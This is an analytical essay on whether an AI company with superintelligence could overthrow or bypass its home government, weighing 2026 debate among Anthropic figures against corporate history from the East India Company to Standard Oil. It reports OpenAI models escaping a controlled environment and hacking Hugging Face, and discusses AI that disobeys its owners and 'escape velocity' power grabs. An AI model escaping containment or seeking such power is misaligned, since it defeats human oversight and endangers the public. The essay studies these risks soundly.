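# Could a company that controls superintelligence overthrow or bypass national governments? The case for and against, and the record of earlier corporate power

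## What would it mean for a company to overthrow or bypass a government?

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work, including research, strategy and engineering. If one of them succeeds, its own government might no longer be able to tell it what to do. The company might overthrow a government, which means removing it or taking command of it by force or the threat of force. Or it might bypass the government, leaving ministers and parliament in place but unable to decide or enforce anything important against the company's will.

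In August 2026, a rumour brought this question into public discussion. Gavin Baker, an investor who runs Atreides Management, said on the podcast *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him about a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei had supposedly said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports that, in Baker's account, governments would be the only other actors left.

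Baker was repeating what others had told him, and Anthropic denied it. Sholto Douglas, who works on the company's infrastructure, said the story was "completely false". Its communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker then thanked Douglas "for setting the record straight", but insisted that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it (Benzinga, *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*). Amodei posted a long answer on 15 August that did not mention the alleged remark. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and a host of the podcast, pointed out the omission two days later (The Indian Express, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*). The rumour is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks, and little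 depends on it.

Amodei wrote that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power, and that the cause is the scaling laws rather than regulation. Scaling laws are the regular pattern by which models get better as developers use more computing power to build them, so whoever can pay for the most chips tends to get the best model. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, help only somewhat, because running them at scale also takes chips. Baker feared that regulation would hand AI to a few chosen companies and politicians. Amodei called the choice between regulated concentration and wide distribution a false one, and argued that good rules could restrain the leading companies while leaving room for smaller ones. Kahn adds that Amodei was not predicting that only one or a few companies would exist. Amodei and Baker agree that concentrated control of AI is dangerous, but disagree about whether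 regulation makes it worse.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. The companies have the data centres, the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. The essay argues that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". As the chief executive of an AI company, Amodei has an obvious motive to rank his own industry low, and another to talk up the power of what it sells. But the companies' lack of legitimacy and state infrastructure is the right thing to examine.

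### What a state has and a company lacks

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard definition of a state in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*: the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A government in exile claims this monopoly unsuccessfully, because nobody at home obeys it. Force is "legitimate" in this sense if people by and large accept the user's right to use it, whether or not it is morally good. They accept, for example, that a police officer may lock someone up and that a neighbour may not. Violence by muggers and gangs doesn't end the monopoly as long as the state can usually punish them. A state can also license others to use force, which is why a guard in an armoured van may carry a gun.

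A company, by contrast, is created by law. Anthropic exists as a company because Delaware registered it. Its shares, contracts, patents and bank accounts have value because courts will uphold them and, if necessary, officers will enforce the courts' orders. Anthropic's executives can fire an employee, but they can't jail one. A company's home state is the country whose law creates it and where its leaders and main assets are located. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that is the United States.

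This puts a company at a disadvantage from the start in any fight with its home state, because it relies on that state's courts and police to keep possession of the assets it would fight with. A company that could hold, power and staff its data centres without any court's support would be a different kind of organisation from today's AI companies.

A company could overthrow a government by replacing its ruler, as the East India Company did in Bengal in 1757, when its troops defeated the ruler and it put another man on the throne. A company could bypass a government if the country's tax office, hospitals, power grid and air defences all ran on its AI. If parliament voted to break the company up, the company could refuse to comply. The ministry's case files, its payroll and the system that dispatches the police would all be on machines that the company could switch off. The law would never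 take effect, even though there had been no violence and the same ministers were still in office.

Ordinary lobbying falls well short of overthrowing or bypassing a government. Companies often talk governments out of bills, but a government that gives in to donors or worried voters could still have decided otherwise. The test for bypass is whether a government could enforce its decision if it were determined to. Some cases will be hard to judge, because a government that expects to lose may never try.

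Some of the dependence in the imagined case already exists. Britain's government is assessing how losing access to the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would harm the country, according to a *Financial Times* story that Kahn summarises. The Trump administration prompted the assessment when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Britain depended on the company's product, but the US government controlled access to it. A company could therefore be beyond the reach of one government and well within the reach of another, and its home government is the hardest for it to overthrow or bypass.

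### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Amodei describes very powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his January essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. This image is more useful for thinking about politics than a single giant brain, because it describes a workforce the size of a large country's, employed by one company and able to plan campaigns, break into computers, design weapons and write persuasive messages to every voter individually.

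An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. A model that is good at AI research finds better ways to train the next model, which is then a better researcher and finds the next improvement sooner. This cycle may stall, since research also takes chips, electricity and time to run experiments. If it doesn't, a small head start could turn into a large one. Amodei calls this the risk of a "runaway advantage", in which the leader keeps extending its lead and others can't catch up. Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others were concerned enough to sign a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, which Willison (2026) described in early August.

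As of December 2026 no company has superintelligence in this sense. The best models outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of mental work but trail ordinary people at others. Part of the loop is already running. Axios put the share of Anthropic's programming done by AI at 90% in January, and Willison put it at 80% in August, so the exact share is uncertain, but both estimates are well above half. Willison also notes that an OpenAI model cut the company's cost of serving its models by 20%, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 designed a chip. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. But Kahn reports an August test of 70 unfamiliar games with hidden rules, each of which at least one person had solved on the first attempt. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, solved a fifth of the hardest ones. Stronger models have come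 out since. Amodei forecast in January that, if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans "at essentially everything" within a few years.

### Two assumptions

A company could use superintelligence to defeat a government only if the AI obeyed the company, which it might not. If the AI pursues goals of its own, the company is the first to lose control, and its government is probably in trouble as well. That is a different danger with different remedies, and Amodei treats it separately from the misuse of AI by states and large organisations. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason not to take obedience for granted, since the models had got out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. But obedience is what makes the company itself dangerous, because an owner with bad intentions can do more with an AI that reliably does what the owner wants.

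The question also assumes that one company is well ahead of the others. At present none is. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "neck-and-neck". While that lasts, a government threatened by one of them can turn to the other for help. The lead one company would need before the other could no longer help depends on what superintelligence can do with a few months' head start.

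A forum essay prompted by the August exchange, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, puts the two conditions together. It defines an AI hegemon as a company or government that superintelligence has made so strong, economically or politically, that its rivals could not hold it in check even by joining forces. A company becomes one by reaching "escape velocity", a self-sustaining level of power that it passes before the actors it threatens can notice, coordinate and respond. Speed therefore matters as much as size, because the same rise spread over ten years would give everyone else time to unite and would be much less likely to produce a hegemon. One commenter objected that after a fast transition the entity in charge would probably not be human, which brings back the doubt about whether a superintelligence would obey the company.

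The essay cites the growth of Anthropic's revenue, from an annual rate of $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, as an early sign of escape velocity. It then describes a scenario in which a company reaches tens of trillions of dollars in revenue in under four years, which would be more than the US federal budget.

### How big the companies are beside the US government

Anthropic had to publish much of its accounts when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The company figures below come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) and Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The government figures cover the fiscal year that ended on 30 September and come from WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) and, for defence, Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026).

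| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, market value at first close | $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting all potential shares |
| OpenAI, valuation reportedly sought from investors | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic, revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| OpenAI, annual rate of revenue, autumn 2026 | $50 billion |
| US federal spending | $7.40 trillion |
| US federal receipts | $5.40 trillion |
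| US defence spending | $917 billion |

Anthropic's nine months of revenue would pay for about 39 hours of US federal spending. Google is a partial exception among AI companies because its parent, Alphabet, took in roughly $400 billion in 2025, though most of that came from advertising. The AI companies have no soldiers, while the United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, not counting reserves, the National Guard or the police.

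Revenue has also fallen short of the path in the forum essay. If Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing at its early 2026 pace, it would have passed $100 billion by mid-August. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, puts it at $65 billion that month, and the third-quarter revenue of $17 billion given by Anews implies about the same rate. That is still startling growth for any company. But Anthropic reportedly expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion by 2028, according to Benzinga, which would be about a fifth of what the US now spends on defence. An intelligence explosion could push revenue above that forecast, but there is no sign of one in the revenue so far.

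A deeper problem with the table is that its rows measure different things. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, and it reflects what investors expect of all future profits. When Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price, its market value rose by about $600 billion by Anews's count, and roughly half of that rise had gone by the close, though the company had the same chips and staff all day. Apple, at $5.1 trillion in HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81 billion in largest IPO ever*, is worth nearly three times as much as Anthropic on the most generous count, yet few people fear that Apple will overthrow the US government. Shareholders also can't spend the full sum, because selling shares in bulk would sink the price. And because shares are legal claims upheld by the home state's courts, they might be worth nothing in an open fight with that state.

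Revenue is at least real money, but much of it is already committed. Anews reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within 12 months. That $70 billion is about a year's revenue at the latest rate. Anthropic's customers can also leave, which most taxpayers can't do. When taxes fall short, a government with good credit borrows, as the US did to cover a $1.99 trillion gap in fiscal 2026.

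Comparing a company's market value with a country's GDP, as headlines often do, is misleading because market value is what the company is worth at one moment, while GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Comparing revenue with GDP is only a little better, because a company's revenue includes what it passes on to suppliers, while GDP counts each firm's added value once. A government can tax GDP but does not own it. In an emergency, it can also conscript people and requisition property. Budget tables do not record these powers.

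The outcome of a confrontation depends on who will carry out whose orders, and financial figures are a poor guide to that. Today they overstate the power of AI companies, which have trillion-dollar valuations but no troops. If a company ever ran 50 million AI systems that worked as tireless experts, the figures would understate its power, because its accounts would include the work it sold to customers but not the work it kept for itself. Computing commitments are a better guide to that possibility than the share price, since chips limit how many such workers a company could run at once.

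## Have companies ever conquered or toppled states?

Companies have overthrown states, although people who doubt that a corporate takeover could happen sometimes say otherwise. After its victory in Bengal, the East India Company, a trading firm based in London, conquered or dominated most of India. Later companies toppled an African king, helped bring down two Central American governments and funded a breakaway state in the Congo. But none of them defeated its own home state, and nearly all the governments they defeated were weak or divided.

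### A company with the powers of a state

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its charter on 31 December 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) draws on the Company's archives to list the powers it gained later: from 1661 it could raise troops and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, in 1669 the Crown gave it Bombay, and from 1677 it could mint money. The historian Philip Stern coined the term "company-state" for a chartered company that also governs. According to a review in Connections, Stern thinks the Company was a political body from its origins, while the older view is that it began as a trader and later came to rule by accident.

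Monarchs gave these powers away because they were too weak to use them. Phillips and Sharman (2020) point out in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* that European states of the time could barely govern their own territory, let alone pay for fleets and armies in Asia or supervise their people there. A company could raise long-term money from investors. It had its own ships and guns, which was cheaper than hiring protection, and it kept its distant agents fairly loyal by letting them trade on their own account. The Dutch East India Company, which worked the same way, did so well that by the late 18th century its governor in Batavia (now Jakarta) ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal set up similar companies but insisted on controlling them, and investors stayed away.

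The charter did not make the Company strong, though. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal empire and lost badly. The emperor, Aurangzeb, ruled over 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry. His forces seized the Company's trading posts and besieged Bombay, and in 1690 its envoys had to beg him for pardon and pay a large fine before it could trade again. About 70 years later, the Company took control of the empire's richest province with an army of about 3,000. It had grown by then, but it succeeded mainly because the empire had weakened.

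### From Plassey to the taxes of Bengal

After Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire broke up into provinces whose governors, called nawabs, obeyed the emperor in name only. Bengal supplied most of the Company's trade. In 1756 its nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company clerk turned soldier, retook the town in January 1757 with the help of a Royal Navy squadron.

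Clive then joined a plot against the nawab with the Jagat Seth family, Bengal's leading bankers, and Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's chief commanders, who wanted the throne. On 23 June Clive's 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, met an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. The large part of that army under Mir Jafar stood aside. The nawab fled, but Mir Jafar's side caught and killed him. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums. Plassey was as much a coup as a battle, because people inside the nawab's own government decided the outcome.

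The Company then fully bypassed the government by ruling through nawabs it installed. It replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim in 1760 when money ran short, then restored Mir Jafar when Mir Qasim resisted. Clive told the directors that keeping a nawab in name only would spare them quarrels with other Europeans while the revenue went to the Company.

Mir Qasim allied with the nawab of neighbouring Awadh and the emperor, Shah Alam II, and fought back. At Buxar in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000, by the National Army Museum's count. The museum credits European training and weapons for the victory. Unlike at Plassey, no enemy commander had agreed in advance to stand aside, so Buxar is much better evidence that the Company could win by fighting.

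The next year the defeated emperor gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. As Talking Points Memo observes, those taxes could then pay for conquests elsewhere. The Company used the revenue to hire soldiers, who won more land to tax. This is the closest example in corporate history to the self-sustaining rise that the forum essay on the Baker rumour called "escape velocity". The Company raised its tax rates even during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and by some estimates as many as ten million, according to NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*.

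The size of the Company's army is less certain than popular accounts suggest. NDTV gives a peak of about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of Britain's own army, in its report on an August 2026 *New York Times* essay by William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company. The essay's text, reprinted as DT Next's *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*, gives 200,000 by 1803. Both figures are high for 1803. Adding up the figures in *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia entry, gives about 18,000 men across the Company's three regional armies in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. NIOS, India's open-schooling institute, puts the total at about 200,000 in 1824, and Cartwright, in *The Armies of the East India Company*, says it eventually passed 250,000. So 260,000 fits the Company's later decades. The two-to-one ratio also fits the peaceful 1820s better than 1805, when Britain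 had a large army to fight Napoleon.

Parliament put the Company's policy under government supervision in 1784. Before then, the Company was largely independent and had tens of thousands of soldiers. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that it had 50,000. The Company raised most of its famous giant army later, under government supervision.

### Why the Company won

Most of the soldiers who conquered India for the Company were Indian. On the Coromandel coast in 1767, it employed about 2,500 Europeans and 15,500 sepoys (Indian infantry). The sepoys enlisted largely because the Company paid on time, which many Indian rulers did not. It could do so because Indian bankers lent it money and moved its tax revenue to wherever the army was. The bankers did this because the Company usually repaid them.

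The Company also got its opponents to pay for its troops, through what it called subsidiary alliances. An Indian ruler accepted Company troops as protection and covered their cost. The South African Military History Society describes the main advantage as keeping more and more troops at the allies' expense. The arrangement protected the ruler from his neighbours but left him vulnerable to the Company. Because the Mughal empire had split into competing states, the Company could usually find a ruler who feared a neighbour more than the British. A united India could have refused the bargain, as Aurangzeb's empire had in effect done in the 1680s.

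The Company also had the British state's help in conquering the subcontinent. The Crown lent it regiments and warships, including the squadron that retook Calcutta. The Lowy Institute's *Book review original corporate raiders*, a review of Dalrymple's 2019 book *The Anarchy*, ranks Parliament's backing above the other causes of the Company's success, including the fractured empire and the money that a joint-stock company could raise. That ranking is debatable, since British backing hadn't saved the Company in 1690.

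The same dependence on other people nearly destroyed the Company in 1857, when much of its Bengal army mutinied. Its power had always depended on many thousands of soldiers, clerks and lenders finding it worthwhile to serve the Company or lend it money.

### How Britain absorbed it

Srivastava examined records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 and found that they made bolder claims about its right to govern as its territory grew. Before the Company gained Bengal, they treated the power to govern as a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament, but afterwards they increasingly treated it as the Company's own right. Discussion of these rights at directors' meetings between 1750 and 1775 peaked in 1773, when Parliament first moved to regulate the Company.

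Parliament first demanded money, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay £400,000 a year in return for Parliament dropping its claim to the Bengal revenues. Within a few years it couldn't pay. War, corruption and lost tea sales had drained its finances, and in 1772 a London banker who had gambled on its shares fled his creditors and set off a financial panic. The directors asked the government for help, and in 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million. The Regulating Act, passed the same year, set up a governor-general in Bengal and made the Company show ministers its correspondence on political and military affairs. The directors had said they would rather go without the loan than accept such terms, but the Company's need for a rescue left them little bargaining power.

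The East India Company did have allies in Parliament. According to Dalrymple, about 40% of MPs were shareholders. NDTV makes a narrower claim that is easier to believe: in the 1770s, about a quarter of MPs either held shares or drew Company pay. Employees who came home rich, known as "nabobs", bought seats in Parliament. According to Talking Points Memo, their ready cash frightened the landed nobility, whose own wealth was tied up in estates. These connections helped the Company. Lord North, the prime minister, avoided a fight over whether Bengal belonged to the Company or the Crown. When the Commons demanded the recall of Warren Hastings, the governor-general, in 1782, the directors agreed in August but reversed their decision in October.

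The East India Company came closest to toppling the government in London in 1783, and it needed the king's help. Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, introduced a bill to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The bill passed the Commons easily, but the Company campaigned hard against it, and George III let it be known that any lord who voted for it was no friend of his. The Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the government. Less than a year later, in August 1784, the Company lost much of its independence anyway. The next prime minister, William Pitt, had enjoyed its support, but his India Act created a board of six commissioners with the final say over its political and military affairs. Pitt's act was gentler than Fox's bill mainly because it let the Company's directors keep handing out jobs in India.

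Control from London was still loose. The 1784 act forbade wars of conquest, but governors in India fought them anyway, because getting an answer from London took about ten months. Edmund Burke, who called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", led the prosecution when Parliament impeached Hastings for abuses of power. The trial ran from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal, but it drew the British public's attention to Company rule and established that the Company's governors had to answer to Parliament.

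After that, Parliament reduced the Company's powers each time its charter came up for renewal. The act of 1813 ended its monopoly on trade with India, as rival merchants had long wanted. The act of 1833 ended its trading altogether and left it as a contractor administering India for the British government. The act of 1853 took away most of the directors' power over appointments by opening the Indian civil service to competitive examination. After the uprising of 1857, which British troops helped to put down, Parliament transferred India and the Company's army to the Crown.

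In 1858 the Company responded with a petition, written by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had worked for it for 35 years. Some of its European soldiers protested the transfer because nobody had asked their consent or offered them a bonus for re-enlisting, and about 10,000 took their discharge and went home. Nobody fought for the Company. Its officers were British subjects with families and pensions in Britain, and any army it sent against London would have needed months at sea and had to get past the Royal Navy.

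The Company's allies in Parliament could delay state control but not prevent it, because they mostly wanted income. The 1833 act guaranteed shareholders a fixed annual dividend from India's taxes, so they would be paid even if the Company stopped ruling and trading. An MP with Company shares could therefore vote for state control without losing his dividend. The Company also repeatedly had to ask Parliament for charters, loans and regiments, and it lost something nearly every time.

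Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states did well while their home states were weak, and declined as those states learned to collect taxes, run professional civil services and fight on other continents. Governing large territories also cost more than trade brought in. The Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its governing powers in Canada in 1870.

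### Later companies and smaller states

In the 1880s and 1890s, European governments revived the chartered company to conquer Africa. In 1893 the British South Africa Company, founded by Cecil Rhodes, conquered the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe, using largely its own troops. Several hundred Company volunteers with machine guns, supported by colonial police and African auxiliaries, defeated the Ndebele army within weeks, and King Lobengula fled.

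Two years later the same company attacked a stronger opponent, the South African Republic, or Transvaal. This small state was run by Boers, farmers of mostly Dutch descent, and had become rich from gold. Rhodes was by then also prime minister of Britain's Cape Colony. Under the plan, foreigners working in the Johannesburg gold mines would rise up, and Leander Starr Jameson, the Company's administrator, would ride in to help them. The rising stalled, but Jameson set off anyway on 29 December 1895 with about 500 men, most of them Company police. The Boers called out their farmers, who had modern rifles and knew the country. They surrounded the column, and it surrendered on 2 January.

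Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, publicly disowned the raid, though historians still argue about how much he knew beforehand. A London court sent Jameson to prison, Rhodes resigned as prime minister, and the British government took command of the Company's police. Defeating the Transvaal and its Boer ally, the Orange Free State, later took Britain more than two years and over 400,000 troops. Phillips and Sharman count the British South Africa Company among the loss-making failures of the revival of chartered companies.

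The American Samuel Zemurray had more success with hired soldiers in Honduras. The US State Department was arranging a loan to the country under which American officials would collect its customs duties, and Zemurray's banana business, later the Cuyamel Fruit Company, stood to lose its tax privileges. Zemurray gave Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president, a ship, weapons and the services of two American mercenaries, Lee Christmas and Guy Molony. US agents in New Orleans were watching the group but failed to stop it from sailing. The Honduran government was deep in debt and had a weak army, and in January 1911 the rebels took the port of La Ceiba. US warships then restricted the fighting, and American diplomats brokered a settlement under which President Miguel Dávila stepped down. Bonilla won the election that followed and gave Zemurray generous concessions.

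Honduras is the one case here in which a businessman defeated his own government's declared policy. He could do it because Washington cared little who was president of Honduras. The US Navy could have quickly reversed the result but didn't try.

In 1954 the United States overthrew the government of Guatemala, which had taken land from an American company, United Fruit. Under President Jacobo Árbenz, the government had begun in 1952 to take unused land from large estates and give it to peasants. It took some 400,000 acres from United Fruit, the country's largest landowner, and offered about $1.2 million, the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf. The CIA then armed a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas, sent planes to bomb the capital and ran a radio station that reported a large invasion. Guatemala's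 army of several thousand could have beaten the exiles, but its officers feared that American troops would follow, so they abandoned Árbenz, who resigned on 27 June.

Historians disagree about how much United Fruit mattered to the 1954 coup in Guatemala. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), put the company near the centre. It had lobbied for years, and the secretary of state and the head of the CIA, the brothers John Foster and Allen Dulles, had both been partners in a law firm that had worked for it. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), gives much more weight to fear of communism. Árbenz was close to Guatemala's communists, and their former leader told Gleijeses that the United States would have acted even if the country had grown no bananas. Gleijeses is more convincing on the decision itself, since American officials had strategic reasons of their own,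 though the company's lobbying may have shaped how they saw Árbenz. United Fruit did not control American policy well enough to prevent an antitrust suit. The US Justice Department brought one within days of Árbenz's resignation, and it eventually made the company sell part of its business.

In the Congo, a mining company helped fund a secession. Eleven days after the country became independent from Belgium in 1960, its richest province, Katanga, declared independence under Moïse Tshombe. Union Minière, a Belgian firm, paid its taxes to Tshombe instead of the Congolese government, and Katanga depended on that money. Belgium first sent troops and then supplied officers for Katanga's own force, who served alongside foreign mercenaries. The secession failed even though the Congolese state was extremely weak, its army having mutinied in the first week of independence. Belgium never recognised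 Katanga and later moved towards the United Nations' position, and UN troops ended the secession by force in January 1963. Four years later the Congo nationalised Union Minière's mines.

### Are technology companies as powerful as the East India Company?

Dalrymple now thinks that today's largest corporations resemble the East India Company in many ways, and that the resemblance is growing. His earlier book *The Anarchy*, as quoted by History News Network, called them "tame beasts" beside the militarised Company. His new essay calls a similar passage from that book "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age".

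The essay's best evidence is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. After Russia destroyed much of Ukraine's communications network in 2022, Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink to fly drones and aim artillery. Musk then declined to provide coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval attack. His refusal limited what a government at war could do. But Ukraine was a foreign state with few alternatives, fighting for survival. It was more like an Indian ruler who depended on East India Company troops than like the British Parliament.

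On domestic influence, Dalrymple reports that tech firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and that Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections and received a powerful government office. The parallel with the Company's friends in Parliament is fair, though the Company's political campaign eventually failed. Dalrymple is less convincing when he describes tech leaders as stepping straight into federal power because the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in its reserve in June 2025. Lieutenant colonels take orders from colonels, so the army may have gained more control over the executives than they gained over the army.

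The Company was also far bigger relative to its home state than Anthropic is. Dalrymple puts its annual spending in Britain at about a quarter of the British government's. An American company would have to spend about $1.85 trillion a year to match that share. Anthropic's computing bill for the coming year is about 1% of US federal spending.

The comparison also makes the Company sound more independent than it was. According to the essay, the Company answered only to its shareholders and conquered India between 1756 and 1803, but for the last 19 of those years it also answered to Pitt's commissioners. In an earlier interview with Time, Dalrymple described the later Company more accurately as "a sort of public-private partnership". *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the Company as a precedent for private bodies with state-like powers, but argues against treating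 governments and AI companies as natural enemies, because each often makes the other stronger. The Company and Britain strengthened each other for most of two centuries.

A company can do its home state great harm without wanting to replace it. Dalrymple's example is the Tea Act of 1773, which Parliament passed partly to keep the Company solvent. The act let the Company ship its unsold tea straight to America and provoked the Boston Tea Party. Colonists had been resisting British taxes since 1765, so Dalrymple's claim that the act lost Britain 13 colonies is too strong.

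The largest difference is where the power is located. According to Srivastava, Parliament complained in the early 1800s that a body like the Company would endanger "the stability of the state" if its wealth were not so far away. The wealth of America's AI companies is mostly at home, so by that reasoning they are the greater danger. They are also much easier to seize, because police could reach the head offices of Anthropic and OpenAI in an hour, while a British order took five months to reach Calcutta.

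Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", and counts 85 years from Parliament's first serious intervention to the British state's takeover of the East India Company. Britain could take that long because the Company still needed its charters, loans and ships. A government facing an AI company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have only months, and it could not assume that the company would still need it by then.

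## What happened when industrial giants clashed with their own governments?

American, Russian and Chinese governments have beaten some of their largest companies much faster than Britain gained control of the East India Company, sometimes within days. The companies fought back in courts, elections and newspapers, and several of their owners ended up richer. None of the companies used force against the officials who came to enforce the law.

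### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil made kerosene for lamps. In the first three months of 1872 Rockefeller bought out, shut down or bankrupted 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland. By the late 1880s the company controlled 90% of American refineries, according to the Library of Congress (2020). It could promise a railway 60 carloads of oil a day, so it got discounts that smaller refiners couldn't get.

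Ohio was the first to act against Standard Oil. Since 1882 a group of trustees, including Rockefeller, had held the shares of some 40 companies and run them as one business. Ohio's supreme court declared the trust void in March 1892. The federal government later alleged that the trustees only pretended to comply, moving their shares in 64 companies into 20 others that they also controlled. A single state also had little power over a company that could move its legal home to another state. In 1899 the owners put the whole business under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was friendlier.

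In October 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt heard that Standard Oil had given $100,000 to his election campaign. In his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to George B. Cortelyou* (1904), he asked his campaign manager to return the money so that he would not appear to owe the company anything. He wrote again the next day, noting that Standard Oil opposed his Bureau of Corporations, a new federal office that investigated big business. A Standard Oil executive later testified that the campaign never returned the money. If the donation was meant to buy protection, it failed, because Roosevelt's government sued the company in 1906.

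The government filed its suit on 15 November 1906 under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids monopolising trade. Standard Oil's lawyers replied that the same people had always owned all these companies, so combining them had removed no competition. A federal court ordered the company dissolved in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision in 1911, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). The justices treated the owners' "tardiness or reluctance" in obeying Ohio as evidence that they meant to monopolise (*The Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. The United States*, 1911). But they gave the company at least six months to break up, instead of the lower court's 30 days. They also lifted a ban on its trade between states during the break-up, because the public needed the oil.

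Standard Oil split into 34 companies, and its shareholders received a stake in each. Rockefeller owned nearly 30% of the shares and gained greatly from the split, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. By 1916 newspapers were calling him the world's first billionaire. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* concludes that the break-up changed the monopoly's legal structure but left the concentration of wealth and market power mostly intact. The essay overstates its case when it says that several of the new companies "immediately" recombined, since the largest reunion, between Exxon and Mobil, came in 1999. The break-up also wasn't the only source of Rockefeller's gains. Time's *Last Titan* points out that gasoline multiplied the fortune he had already made from kerosene.

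Time also argues that independent oil companies would have curbed Standard Oil anyway as cars spread. The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Trust-Busting* agrees that the company's share of refining was already falling by the early 1900s. The government beat a company past its peak, so the 1911 breakup is weaker evidence of what would happen to a company whose lead was still growing.

### J. P. Morgan

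The government twice needed the banker J. P. Morgan, though it could do without Rockefeller. Louis Brandeis's *Other People's Money* (1913) estimated that Morgan's firm and its associates held financial power in at least 32 companies with a combined capitalisation of $17.3 billion. They also controlled 34 banks and trust companies with nearly $2 billion in deposits. The federal government spent about $0.7 billion a year at the time. Morgan owned little of this himself, and when he died in 1913 he left about $68 million, not counting his art. Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that Morgan's power came from deciding where other people's savings went.

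In 1895 the US Treasury was running out of gold. It had promised to exchange paper dollars for gold on demand, and frightened holders were rushing to do so. Congress was unwilling to authorise another public loan (Moen and Rodgers, 2025, *The 1895 and 1896 Transactions to Replenish the US Treasury*). President Grover Cleveland at first refused to see J. P. Morgan, for fear of appearing to bow to Wall Street, but gave in the next morning. Morgan's lawyers had found a Civil War law that let the Treasury issue bonds to buy coin without asking Congress. According to American Heritage, Morgan and the Rothschilds, a European banking family, agreed to supply 3.5 million ounces of gold in exchange for bonds and to keep it from flowing straight out again. Financial History (2026) estimates that Morgan's syndicate earned about $2 million on the deal.

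Cleveland badly needed Morgan's help to protect the gold standard, but for less than a year. Once Morgan's contract expired, the gold drained away again, and by the end of 1895 the reserve had fallen below $50 million, half the level that Congress required. Gordon (2020) is therefore too generous to Morgan when he says, in *How Pierpont Morgan Saved the Gold Standard*, that the gold standard was safe within a couple of months. In January 1896 the Treasury offered $100 million of bonds to the public, which ordered far more, and within weeks the reserve was above $128 million, according to *Bond Issues*.

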